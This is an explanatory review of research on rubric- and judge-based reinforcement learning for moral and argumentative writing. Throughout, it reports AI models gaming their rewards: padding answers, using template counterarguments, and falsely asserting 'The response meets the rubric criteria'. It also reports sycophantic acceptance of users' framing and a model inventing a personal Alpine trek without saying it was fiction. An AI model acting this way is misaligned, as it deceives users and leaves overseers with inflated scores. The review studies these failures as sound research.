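De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the trained model on three datasets it wasn't trained on. MoralChoice has scenarios with two options, including 680 in which neither is clearly right. ELEPHANT has 1,391 posts from people seeking advice about everyday conflicts, along with versions told from the opposite perspective. A model shows moral sycophancy if it sides with the narrator in both versions, and it accepts the user's framing if it goes along with a questionable assumption in the post, for instance by explaining how to get an apology from a sister without asking whether she owes one. In MORABLES, the model picks the moral of a fable from five options.

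The table also includes the untrained model prompted with four worked examples, either random or chosen to demonstrate the desired behaviour.

| | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, random examples | Untrained, chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Sides with the narrator both times | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
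| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not compared | not compared |

Training halved the effect of option order and nearly eliminated hedged advice, but it made no real difference to sycophancy. After training, the model accepted users' framing more often and understood fables slightly less well.

The fable result doesn't depend on a model judge, and it is too large to be chance variation between fables, but picking a fable's moral tests reading as much as moral judgment. The framing figures depend heavily on which model scores the replies. The 4B model scored 5.2% of the untrained model's replies as accepting the framing, while the 31B model scored 54.3% of almost the same replies that way. Both rates rose after training, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

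The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach them, and that the user's premises are the easiest to use. They haven't tested this, but it is plausible given how they trained the model. Every training prompt contained a story, the two values in conflict, the theory to apply and a request for a recommendation, so the model had little to gain by questioning what it was given.

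Presenting both sides wouldn't necessarily help either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated users rewarded answers that agreed with them. Words of contrast raised the reward on political questions, though the researchers had expected them to lower it. Many answers mentioned the opposing belief first and then explained why the user's was right.

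The model's new decisiveness also didn't extend to its role as a judge of human-written arguments. When it reached a verdict, it agreed with people as often as before, but it left 47% of pairs undecided, up from 34%, mostly because its preference changed with the order of the arguments. If training had made the model better at weighing considerations, it would probably have become steadier in both roles.

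### Two variations and a cheaper method

In the main experiment, training acted directly only on the visible answer, not on the model's private reasoning. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues repeated the experiment without this restriction. They also repeated it with invented dilemmas instead of ones from novels. If either choice had caused the disappointing results, changing it should have improved them.

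Both variants were about as steady as the main model when the options swapped places, and both were about four percentage points more sycophantic. Training on the private reasoning as well recovered about two points of the lost accuracy on fables, but it made the model accept users' framing even more often. When trained on invented dilemmas, the model picked up most of the same style at nearly full strength, so the style came from the reward and depended little on Victor Hugo's work.

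The comparison with example prompts is stronger evidence against the idea that steadier verdicts show better judgment. With four random examples, the untrained model was less sensitive to order than the trained one, yet it accepted the user's framing in 81% of replies. Examples chosen to discourage sycophancy reduced it, which training never did. But with them, the model also called 32 of 587 clear-cut cases impossible to resolve, up from 5, and accepted the user's framing far more often than it did without examples.

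### Did the arguments get better?

The experiment was based on the hope that rewarding good argument would produce better arguments, and that a model that argued better would also judge better. At least one of these hopes was wrong here, but the results don't show which. The judge only compared answers within the same group of eight, and no person assessed whether the later arguments were better than the earlier ones. If they weren't, the experiment shows that this reward was a poor one and leaves open whether learning to argue better improves a model's judgment.

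The reward was probably poor. The judge was a 4B model, which is small by current standards, and it was undecided more often on logic than on anything else. It also judged its own writing. No run used a separate judge, so the researchers can't tell whether the new style comes from self-judging or would appear with any reward for overall argument quality. A single overall preference is also an imprecise way to reward the argumentative virtues, some of which the taxonomy leaves out.

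The training was also short and narrow, with 48 updates to the model and 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century Western novels. The researchers ran each version once. The solver treated both duties as absolute, so it could confirm that they conflicted but could not represent one outweighing the other, and that comparison is most of what moral judgment involves in such cases.

The assigned theories may matter most, because a model that argues as a Kantian in one answer and a utilitarian in the next practises advocacy without ever having to decide which theory has the stronger case. The students in Perkins's debate class had similar practice, and it didn't make them any more ready to argue against their own views. It would be more informative to reward a model for choosing a position and revising it when an objection succeeds.

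Moral questions can be judged by more specific criteria. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, for meeting the philosophers' rubrics from MoReBench. A small judge model trained to imitate GPT-5's verdicts applied the rubrics. The best training method raised one model's score from 0.37 to 0.67 and the other's from 0.44 to 0.69.

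These are large gains, but they were measured with the same rubrics used for the reward. The models got better at mentioning what the philosophers had listed, but Zhang and colleagues did not separately test whether the models' decisions also improved. Zhu and Lazar warn that a model can do well on structured moral analysis and still be swayed by irrelevant framing in messier situations. High-scoring answers to a moral question also resembled one another more than high-scoring solutions to a mathematics problem did. This is surprising, because thoughtful people disagree about such moral questions, and it may mean that the rubrics favour one kind of essay.

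### Better results in writing

Rubric rewards look more successful when the aim is good writing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics and used it with about 5,000 training examples to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they call Rubicon. Its average on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions rose from 65.3 to 70.5, compared with 68.1 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

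The tests were separate from the training rubrics, so the results are better evidence than scores on the rubrics themselves. But Huang and colleagues don't name the models that graded the open-ended tests, so it is hard to tell how similar they were to the judges used in training. Results were mixed on tests that a program can check. The score fell by about two points on one instruction-following test and rose by about five on another. The average on mathematics, science and coding problems with known answers hardly changed, going from 73.8 to 73.4.

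The largest gain, from 56.2 to 69.2, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades creative writing. This is the closest the study comes to showing improved judgment. However, the first stage of training also aimed to make the model a better critic, so it may have trained this skill directly. Judging stories is also quite different from judging reasons.

Training on one rubric could also weaken skills that another rewarded. A model trained only on creativity and empathy got about six points worse on two tests of following instructions, while one trained only on following instructions lost about two points on emotional intelligence. Huang and colleagues therefore trained the skills in stages. They also had to add a filter that gave no reward to answers containing praise for the user's question or for the answer itself.

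In one of their own examples, a rubric for plain narrative told the judge to put authenticity first and treat any hint of artificiality as a serious failure. Asked when it had felt most alive, the trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with trembling legs and numb fingers. The original model replied that it was an AI without personal experiences and invited the user to share a story. The trained model may have taken the question as a request for fiction, but it didn't tell the user so. As an answer to the question, the original model's reply was the honest one, even though it was less "authentic" in the rubric's sense.

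Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, did more to keep the final measure independent. They had Qwen3-32B write a rubric for each of 19,000 writing requests and score the answers during training. For the final test they used WritingBench, which has 1,000 writing tasks and its own criteria and trained critic. The smaller of their two models improved from 0.681 to 0.863 on it, and the larger from 0.713 to 0.871. Four experts, who didn't know which model had written each answer, also scored both models higher after training, from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger.

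The improvement is therefore not just a quirk of the training judge, but reinforcement learning produced only part of it. The smaller model was first trained to imitate the best of five answers from Qwen3-32B, with the rubric included in its input. This raised its score to 0.816, and reinforcement learning added the last 0.047. The finished model is also given a rubric, which a separate small model writes for each new request. Like Andrade's students, it is told what a good answer should contain before it starts, so the results don't show how well it would write without a rubric. They also measure the quality of reports, stories and advertisements, and a model could write an excellent report that defends the wrong conclusion.

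### Rewarding the response to an objection

All these rewards mix many qualities. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research experiment that comes closest to rewarding the handling of objections alone. A model answers a question, then argues against its own answer in a separate context, whether or not the answer was right. It then returns to its first role, judges whether the opposing answer is correct, and gives a final answer. It earns rewards for a correct first answer, a correct judgment and a correct final answer. Giving up a right answer and rejecting a valid correction carry equal penalties. The model gets no reward for the objection itself, so it has no incentive to raise weak ones.

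Before training, Qwen3-8B gave in too easily. When it was right and a challenger was wrong, it ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time. When the challenger was right, it ended on the right answer 84.1% of the time. After training, these figures were 88.9% and 53.3%. The model had become much better at defending right answers and much worse at accepting corrections, which might look like plain stubbornness. To check, Abbasloo and Cheng multiply the odds of success in the two situations:

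$$\text{before: } \frac{0.533}{0.467}\times\frac{0.841}{0.159}\approx 6.0 \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \frac{0.889}{0.111}\times\frac{0.533}{0.467}\approx 9.1$$

A model that ignored the content of the challenges would score 1, however often it gave in. The rise from 6.0 to 9.1 means that the model got better at telling good challenges from bad ones, although much of the change in its behavior was that it gave in less often overall. For a second model, Gemma-2 9B, the score rose from 4.6 to 10.6.

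The gains held against almost every outside challenger, including models stronger than the one being trained. Training the same models only to answer correctly didn't produce these gains. The content of the objections also mattered. On nine public benchmarks, the trained Qwen model's accuracy after a challenge rose by 5.9 percentage points, but by only 2.7 when the training challenges were unrelated to the answer.

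This is the best evidence that practice with objections can improve what a model concludes. It also suggests that the pliability in the DeepMind experiment isn't inevitable. But every reward came from an answer key, and a question about free will has no agreed answer, so nobody could have checked whether the model was right to give in. One could still train a model this way on questions with known answers, then test whether it also responds better to good philosophical objections.

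Other researchers reward a model for criticizing answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model solve mathematics problems and write critiques of its solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. The solver received a higher reward when the judge accepted the answer, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. When trained without a critic, the solver learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as its reward rose. Adding the critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. Judges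 became more accurate when models had trained to win debates, but not when models had trained to persuade without an opponent.

An opponent can help because it has an incentive to point out what the judge has missed. In the DeepMind tournament, eight answers competed for the judge's preference but did not reply to one another. The critic also needs limits. In early trials, Kenton and colleagues found that critiques grew longer and won almost every time because the judge favoured length, so they penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of at most 150 words.

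Some rewards for handling objections aim to make a model more convincing rather than to improve its judgment. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) describes a model trained to answer academic reviewers' criticisms, with its own assessment of its replies as the reward. Being more convincing is not a virtue when the reviewer is right. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) proposes a reward for debating a question internally from several perspectives, but combines it with a reward for the correct answer.

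No published experiment seems to have rewarded charitable reconstruction alone. A simple experiment would reward a model for restating a view in terms its supporters accept, then test whether it becomes less likely to side with whoever is telling the story. The ELEPHANT posts would suit this well, because a model that could state the absent sister's case as she would might be less likely to agree with both siblings.

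## How can a model satisfy the criteria without arguing better?

Training a model on a rubric nearly always raises its score on that rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, found two ways the score can rise without the answers getting better. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something that matters. Their experiments cover medicine and science, and no published study seems to have repeated them with philosophical essays, but both problems could easily arise there too.

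### Credit for something the answer lacks

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. Some runs used a cheap, error-prone judge (GPT-4o-mini), and others used a more accurate, more expensive one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit. Three stronger models from different companies then checked these new credits, and the researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

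With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise over time. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase under the weak judge as the 7-billion-parameter one.

The researchers also compared both judges' marks with those of medical experts on a separate set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the weak judge scored 76 and the strong one 80. This small difference on ordinary answers grew large during training, because training makes a model more likely to write whatever the judge overrates. A judge of philosophical arguments could likewise agree closely with experts on a fixed set of arguments and still be easy to exploit.

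Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judges had given each of about 53,000 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into six types. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same. The table gives the four most common types, with invented examples of how each could affect a criterion for argumentative virtue.

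| The judge's mistake | Share of wrong credits | Criterion | Essay that might wrongly get credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts one half of a two-part requirement | 33% | States the strongest objection and answers it | States a strong objection, then repeats the thesis |
| Checks only that the topic matches | 21% | Explains why the opponent thinks nobody deserves blame | Has a respectful paragraph about blame |
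| Infers something the answer never states | 18% | Supplies the premise that the opponent's argument needs | Summarises the argument so vaguely that the judge fills in the premise |
| Accepts a claim without the required explanation | 17% | Draws a distinction and shows how it affects the answer | Defines two senses of "blame" and never uses them |

In philosophy, the hardest of these problems to prevent may be the judge inferring unstated content. A judge that has read a lot of philosophy can easily read a good objection into a vague sentence, as human experts do.

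Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested directly whether a judge's credit depends on the content it is supposed to reward. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for some criterion in medical training, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion but keep the general remarks around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When the researchers deleted general remarks instead, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore removed more credits than deleting general remarks, but it usually didn't change the verdict.

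In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but still gets the credit. An essay that says "there are serious objections to this view" could similarly get credit for raising an objection.

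A model can claim to have met the rubric without doing what it requires. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a small model imitate answers from a larger model that could see each rubric, then trained it on science questions with a rubric reward. One task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The trained model described the derivation without giving it, claimed that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this response full marks, but gave only 0.648 to a model trained by a different method that wrote out the equations.

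By the end of training, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for claims of this kind. When the same judge marked those answers again, with an instruction not to give credit for the claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A philosophy essay could make a similar claim by saying "I have presented the opposing view in its strongest form," which only the opponent is entitled to say under Rapoport's rules.

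Templates can also take over an answer's structure. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that late in training, their model's medical and science answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. The training judge rarely refused credit that a stronger judge would have given, so nearly all its mistakes were in the model's favor. The paper reports that answers got worse first on the criteria that demanded the most content. In science, the criteria on which answers got worse included making comparisons and stating limitations, which are similar to what a philosophy rubric would include.

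Phrases that signal a virtue may be particularly easy for a model to pick up. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built weaknesses into a judge. The model received an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if its answer had some irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. On one set of tasks, the model was exploiting the bonus for words by about step 116, but didn't exploit the one for self-praise until about step 478.

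The researchers explain the difference by how often each feature appeared in good answers early on. The rewarded words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, so the model used them more as it got better at the task. Self-praise was more common in bad answers. This explanation rests on six runs, and in two others the model never exploited the bonus. If it is right, "one might object" would be among the first phrases a model learned to overuse, because good philosophical essays already contain it.

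### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A more accurate judge reduces all these problems, but it can't reward or penalise anything the rubric leaves out. To look for problems the rubric missed, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the original model. The three stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

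Raters also scored several qualities of the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubric. The trained model's score rose by about one point for completeness but fell by 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by about one point. Its answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly listed what to include and rarely listed what to avoid. They had a model classify nearly 13,000 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms", carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based ones, such as not inventing any eligibility rules, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria met by the model being trained rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from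 51.6% to 49.6%.

This imbalance is hard to avoid. A doctor can list the facts a good answer should mention, but there are too many ways an answer could mislead or go off topic to list them all. Criteria for the four argumentative virtues have the same problem. It is natural to write them as things to include, but the ways an objection can miss the point vary from one argument to the next.

The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. When the model satisfied more presence-based criteria than usual on a given prompt, its answer tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, though the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. Satisfying more absence-based criteria was not linked to longer answers. The obvious test would be to change the balance of the rubrics and retrain the model, but nobody did this. Mahmoud and colleagues also point out that the reversal was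 weaker on the HealthBench conversations, whose rubrics give absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight. This adds little support for the explanation, because the model hadn't trained on those rubrics and the judges who rated overall quality didn't see them.

The reversal may also be somewhat exaggerated. The instructions for judging without a rubric were to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is sensible, but it specifically penalises the kind of answer that training had produced. Each setting also had only one training run.

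*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), by another research team, reports a similar reversal in medicine but attributes this one to scoring criteria separately and adding up the points. If every criterion is worth a fixed number of points, a model that gets the crucial decision wrong can make up the lost points on easy criteria. The paper's medical model gained 5.5 points on the kind of rubric used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on doctor-written criteria that were not used in training. Told "My baby has a fever", it wrote over 10,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case.

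The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Summing the scores for each criterion does seem to be part of the problem. When the judge read the same criteria but gave one overall mark, the trained model scored 36.7 on the doctors' criteria instead of 26.0. That is still far below the untrained model's score, so there must be other causes, and a shortage of absence-based criteria could well be one.

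The same study suggests that essays might not suffer in the same way. Quality on separate criteria fell in medicine, science and general dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained writing model in nearly every comparison. In writing, merely naming an item earned no detectable reward. The researchers don't know why writing improved. These tests also didn't measure whether the reasoning was right, and a philosophical essay has to get its reasoning right, just as a medical answer has to get its facts right.

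Judging without a rubric isn't always reliable either. On the science answers, one of the two judges preferred the untrained model in 90% of comparisons, and the other preferred it in about 1%.

### A template beats a better essay

An invented example shows how both problems could affect an essay. The question is whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died. The first essay is mostly a virtue template:

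> I will argue that promises to the dead matter and that we should keep them. Thoughtful people disagree, and they rightly remind us that life is for the living. One might object that keeping such promises is sometimes inconvenient. But convenience isn't everything, so this objection fails. We should also distinguish promises made in private from promises made in public, since both deserve respect. Promises to the dead therefore matter.

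The second essay argues for a similar conclusion but doesn't draw a distinction:

> I can wrong a friend by breaking a promise to her after she has died. The best reason to doubt this is that a wrong must make somebody's life worse, and her life is over. But suppose I promised never to read her diary, and I read it an hour before she dies in her sleep. She never finds out, and her life goes no worse, yet I have wronged her. I find it hard to believe that waiting two hours would have made it all right. Someone could reply that she still existed when I read it. She did, and I can't say exactly why that shouldn't matter. But anyone who says this has given up the idea that a wrong must make a life worse.

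The second essay is plainly better. It explains why someone would deny its thesis, gives a case that challenges that reason, and admits what it can't answer, without needing to draw a distinction.

Suppose a careful judge applies a rubric with four criteria exactly as written. The table shows the points each essay would earn under a loose wording and a stricter one.

| Loose wording | Stricter wording | Weight | First essay, loose | Second essay, loose | First essay, strict | Second essay, strict |
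|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a thesis | States a thesis that someone could deny | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Acknowledges an opposing view | Restates an opposing view as its supporters would | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Raises an objection and replies | Raises a serious objection and answers it or concedes the point | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Draws a distinction | Draws a distinction that affects the answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
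| **Total** | | **10** | **10** | **8** | **2** | **8** |

Under the loose wording, the template scores 1.0 and the second essay scores 0.8 after dividing by the total weight. The judge applied the list correctly, since the template contains everything on it. If these were the only two answers to the prompt, training would favour writing like the template. The second essay could match the template's score by adding the sentence about private and public promises, but this would make the essay worse.

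The stricter wording reverses the result only if the judge enforces it. A judge that gave credit for matching the topic could count "life is for the living" as a restatement of the opposing view, inconvenience as a serious objection, and the distinction as one that affects the answer. The template would then score 1.0 again.

### Do explicit criteria leave fewer loopholes?

None of this shows that developers would do better without rubrics. A judge that gives an overall mark without stated criteria also has weaknesses, and developers can't find them by reading a list of criteria. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that models exploit rewards largely because a single number compresses a complicated aim. Very different answers can then get the same score, and the model comes to favor whichever is easiest to write. Stating the criteria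 separately makes the score match the aim more closely.

Experimental evidence supports this. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to follow instructions using a separate checklist for each request. The model improved on all five benchmarks, while every alternative gave mixed results. On one benchmark, training with checklists raised the score from 78.1 to 84.1, while training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it to 76.1.

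Checklists suit instruction following unusually well, because a request for three examples in a formal tone is nearly one already. The model also learned from a fixed set of answers that the judge had scored beforehand, so it had less opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses than a model whose new answers are scored throughout training. Even so, in early trials it sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

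In *Chasing the Tail*, another paper from Scale AI, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider explicit criteria "harder to game" than scores from a model trained on people's preferences, but they find that the quality of the rubric matters a great deal. They attribute reward hacking mainly to a failure to tell excellent answers from very good ones. They therefore had GPT-4.1 compare some of the best available answers and add criteria to capture the differences. On health questions, a model trained with the original rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger model, and one trained with the improved rubrics won 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged those comparisons, so the gain may partly reflect GPT-4.1's own preferences.

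Explicit criteria probably leave fewer loopholes than an unguided overall score. Mahmoud and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they compared a rubric-trained model with an untrained one and never trained a model on overall marks. Studies that compared the two kinds of training, such as Gunjal and colleagues', usually found that criteria helped. In the DeepMind tournament, where the reward came from an overall preference, the model learned to write "must" more and "because" less. Even so, a single loophole in the criteria is enough for a model to satisfy them with a template.

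### Students and models

Models trained on a rubric, like students who write to one, tend to produce more of what earns points and less of what doesn't, and they find the easiest points first. A safety disclaimer, such as advice to see a doctor, fits almost any medical answer. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the share of disclaimer criteria the model met rose from 26% to 60%, while the share it met of criteria requiring a specific fact rose only from 21% to 34%.

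But students usually know the criteria, whereas the model never saw the rubrics during training and received only a score. When the researchers showed the untrained model the criteria for each medical prompt, the three stronger models gave its answers an average score of 0.75. Without the criteria it scored 0.25, and training with the weak judge never raised this above 0.38. The comparison is a little unfair, because many criteria contain facts that the answer should include. Still, the gap resembles the one between prompted and unprompted students in Perkins's interviews.

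The medical run also involved about a million answers, far more practice than any student gets. With so many attempts, even a rare turn of phrase that the judge happens to score highly is likely to appear, earn a reward and become more common. Students who write contrived counterarguments generally know they are contrived, but a model can learn to write them without any intention to deceive, whether or not it internally represents them as tricks.

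Students also have reasons to think besides the score. The class that wrote empty essays about Hurston's novel had argued about its ending beforehand and could presumably do so again. A student may change their mind because of an objection the rubric ignores. A model starts with habits from its earlier training, and developers often limit how far it can move away from them. Apart from that, a rubric reward does nothing to preserve a good quality it doesn't measure.

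Human readers have one advantage over model judges because they remember earlier answers. Someone who reads a thousand exam essays in a row will notice the same counterargument paragraph recurring, and the AP exam's chief readers have complained about this. A model judge normally scores each answer without seeing the answers to other prompts, so it can't tell the hundredth copy of a template from the first.

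Developers can keep a copy of the model from before training and compare it with the trained model on the same questions. Mahmoud and colleagues did this and found that the trained model scored higher but gave worse answers. A school can't compare its students with copies of themselves who never saw a rubric, which is one reason the argument about the five-paragraph essay has lasted so long.

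## Can a reward be designed that a template does not earn?

If training raises scores but lowers quality, developers can change the reward and try again. It is fairly easy to design a reward that gives few points to a template they have already read. The template about promises to the dead earned 1.0 under loose criteria but only 0.2 under stricter ones, provided the judge applied the stricter ones properly. Doing the same for templates nobody has seen yet is much harder, because training will produce new ones wherever the reward allows it.

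Researchers have tried changing how a rubric's points add up, changing its criteria during training, and searching it for loopholes before training. Their experiments covered medicine, science, finance, conversation and general writing, but not philosophy. Other methods measure the quality of philosophical or moral arguments, but no published study seems to have used them to train a writing model.

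### Scoring an objection by the damage it does

A judge could score each accepted objection by multiplying its centrality by its strength, instead of giving every accepted objection the same points. Cooper and colleagues use this product to measure how much of a position a critique refutes.

The template's objection is that keeping promises to the dead is sometimes inconvenient. Two raters might score it differently and still arrive at the same product of centrality and strength, 0.05. One might say that it attacks the whole thesis but barely weakens it (centrality 1, strength 0.05), and the other that it fully establishes a point the thesis doesn't rule out (centrality 0.05, strength 1).

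The better essay, about secretly reading a friend's diary, considers the objection that a wrong must make somebody's life worse. If the objection is true, the thesis fails, so its centrality is 1. It is plausible but open to doubt, so a reasonable strength, before the essay replies, might be 0.5. The table shows the two essays' scores when the judge multiplies the 3 points available for an objection by its centrality and its strength.

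| Scoring | Template | Diary essay |
|---|---|---|
| Loose wording throughout | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Loose wording, but centrality × strength for the objection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Stricter wording, with centrality × strength for the objection | 0.22 | 0.65 |

The template still wins in the middle row, because one good measure can't make up for an otherwise loose rubric. The template loses nearly all its points for the objection but keeps 3 for acknowledging that people disagree and 2 for a useless distinction.

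The product would also need correcting before it could serve as a reward. Writers often choose their own thesis, so a policy could earn the full reward by defending a silly thesis and then refuting it. A writer with a well-supported thesis would earn little, because no available objection does much damage. A developer would at least have to score the reply too, perhaps by multiplying the product by the share of the damage that the essay repairs or openly concedes.

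Padding is another problem. Under Cooper and colleagues' rules, a critique that refutes one claim and fails against another gets the same product as a critique that only refutes the first claim. Even if 90% of a critique is bad arguments, one good argument usually earns the full product. A policy could therefore list ten objections and score well if one of them works. The separate ratings for correctness and dead weight penalise some of this, so a reward should include them too.

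Whether the reward works then depends on the judge, and Claude Opus 4 gave a product of 0.9 to the failed objection about Aunt Dahlia. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, so a judge mainly needs to rank critiques of the same position correctly. Cooper and colleagues measured this by weighting each ranking mistake by the gap between the expert's ratings. Random guessing had an error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model in 2025, had an error of 0.080. They also warn that a judge could do well by learning a pattern in the dataset, where model-written critiques are mostly weak and the long ones written by the researchers are nearly all strong. Such a judge would reward a policy for writing long critiques in the researchers' style.

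At about ten minutes each, the 1,458 expert ratings in the first version would have taken over 240 hours. A developer only has to collect such ratings once, to train and check a judge. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* offers about half of the rated critiques to other researchers.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a way to stop a policy from offsetting a crucial mistake with easy points. Before training, a model sorts the criteria into a few groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

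$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $G_k$ is the $k$th group and $W_k$ is the total weight of its criteria. The value $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure makes the product 0.

This changes how much reward the policy gains by improving. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and meeting one doesn't affect the chance of meeting another. If the policy already meets two of them every time, improving on the third raises the reward three times as much as it would under a plain sum. If the policy meets each of the other two only one time in ten, the same improvement raises the reward only 3% as much as it would under a plain sum. The policy therefore gains little from collecting one easy point in a group it otherwise fails.

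The researchers tested this on the medical model whose score on doctors' criteria had fallen from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised the score to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. A single overall mark recovered nearly 40% of it. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing, so length alone didn't cause the drop.

The full method also rewrites each group as a single description ending with a "failure clause", which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that forfeits the group's points whatever else the answer contains. The full method brought the score to 36.8, against 34.5 without the failure clauses. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so the wording mattered more there. The method also slightly improved results on WritingBench, from 64.6 to 67.1 for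 the smaller of two models.

None of these rewards brought the medical model back to where it had started. Points from different groups still add up, so the policy kept adding material. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. A model trained only to imitate good answers from the same collection scored 66.3, higher than any model trained with a reward. Imitation had drawbacks elsewhere, including a lower score on hard science questions.

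Grouping wouldn't stop the promise template from earning the reward under loose criteria, because the template meets every criterion. If all four criteria formed one group, the template would score 1 and the diary essay, which draws no distinction, would score 0. Under the stricter wording, a sensible developer would group the thesis, the opposing view and the objection, and leave distinctions separate because many good essays don't need one. The template would then score 0 and the diary essay 0.8.

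A judge that gives one overall mark could recognize without being told that the diary essay needs no distinction, as Sadler's experienced markers would. But a developer can't easily tell which criterion such a judge is applying too generously. Neither method requires expert time beyond writing the original rubric, although a philosopher may have to check that a model has grouped the right criteria.

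### Competing on each virtue separately

A policy can also neglect an entire quality because few criteria mention it. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) had GPT-5.4 sort the criteria for conversation prompts into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. As the total score rose during training, the communication style score stopped improving and the conciseness score fell. The model was listing redundant material to meet more of the other criteria.

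Their remedy makes answers compete within each dimension. For each answer $i$ and dimension $d$, the training algorithm takes the answer's score $r_{i,d}$, subtracts the average for the group of answers, and divides by the standard deviation:

$$z_{i,d} = \frac{r_{i,d} - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

It then averages these values across the dimensions the prompt's rubric covers, so a dimension with ten criteria counts no more than one with a single criterion.

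Xia and colleagues compared this with a plain sum and with Rubric Dropout, which leaves a random part of the rubric out of each score. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 600 steps and averaged its results over the last third of training, when reward hacking usually appears. The table gives the better of two settings for Rubric Dropout.

| Test | Plain sum | Rubric Dropout | Competition within dimensions |
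|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (research questions) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

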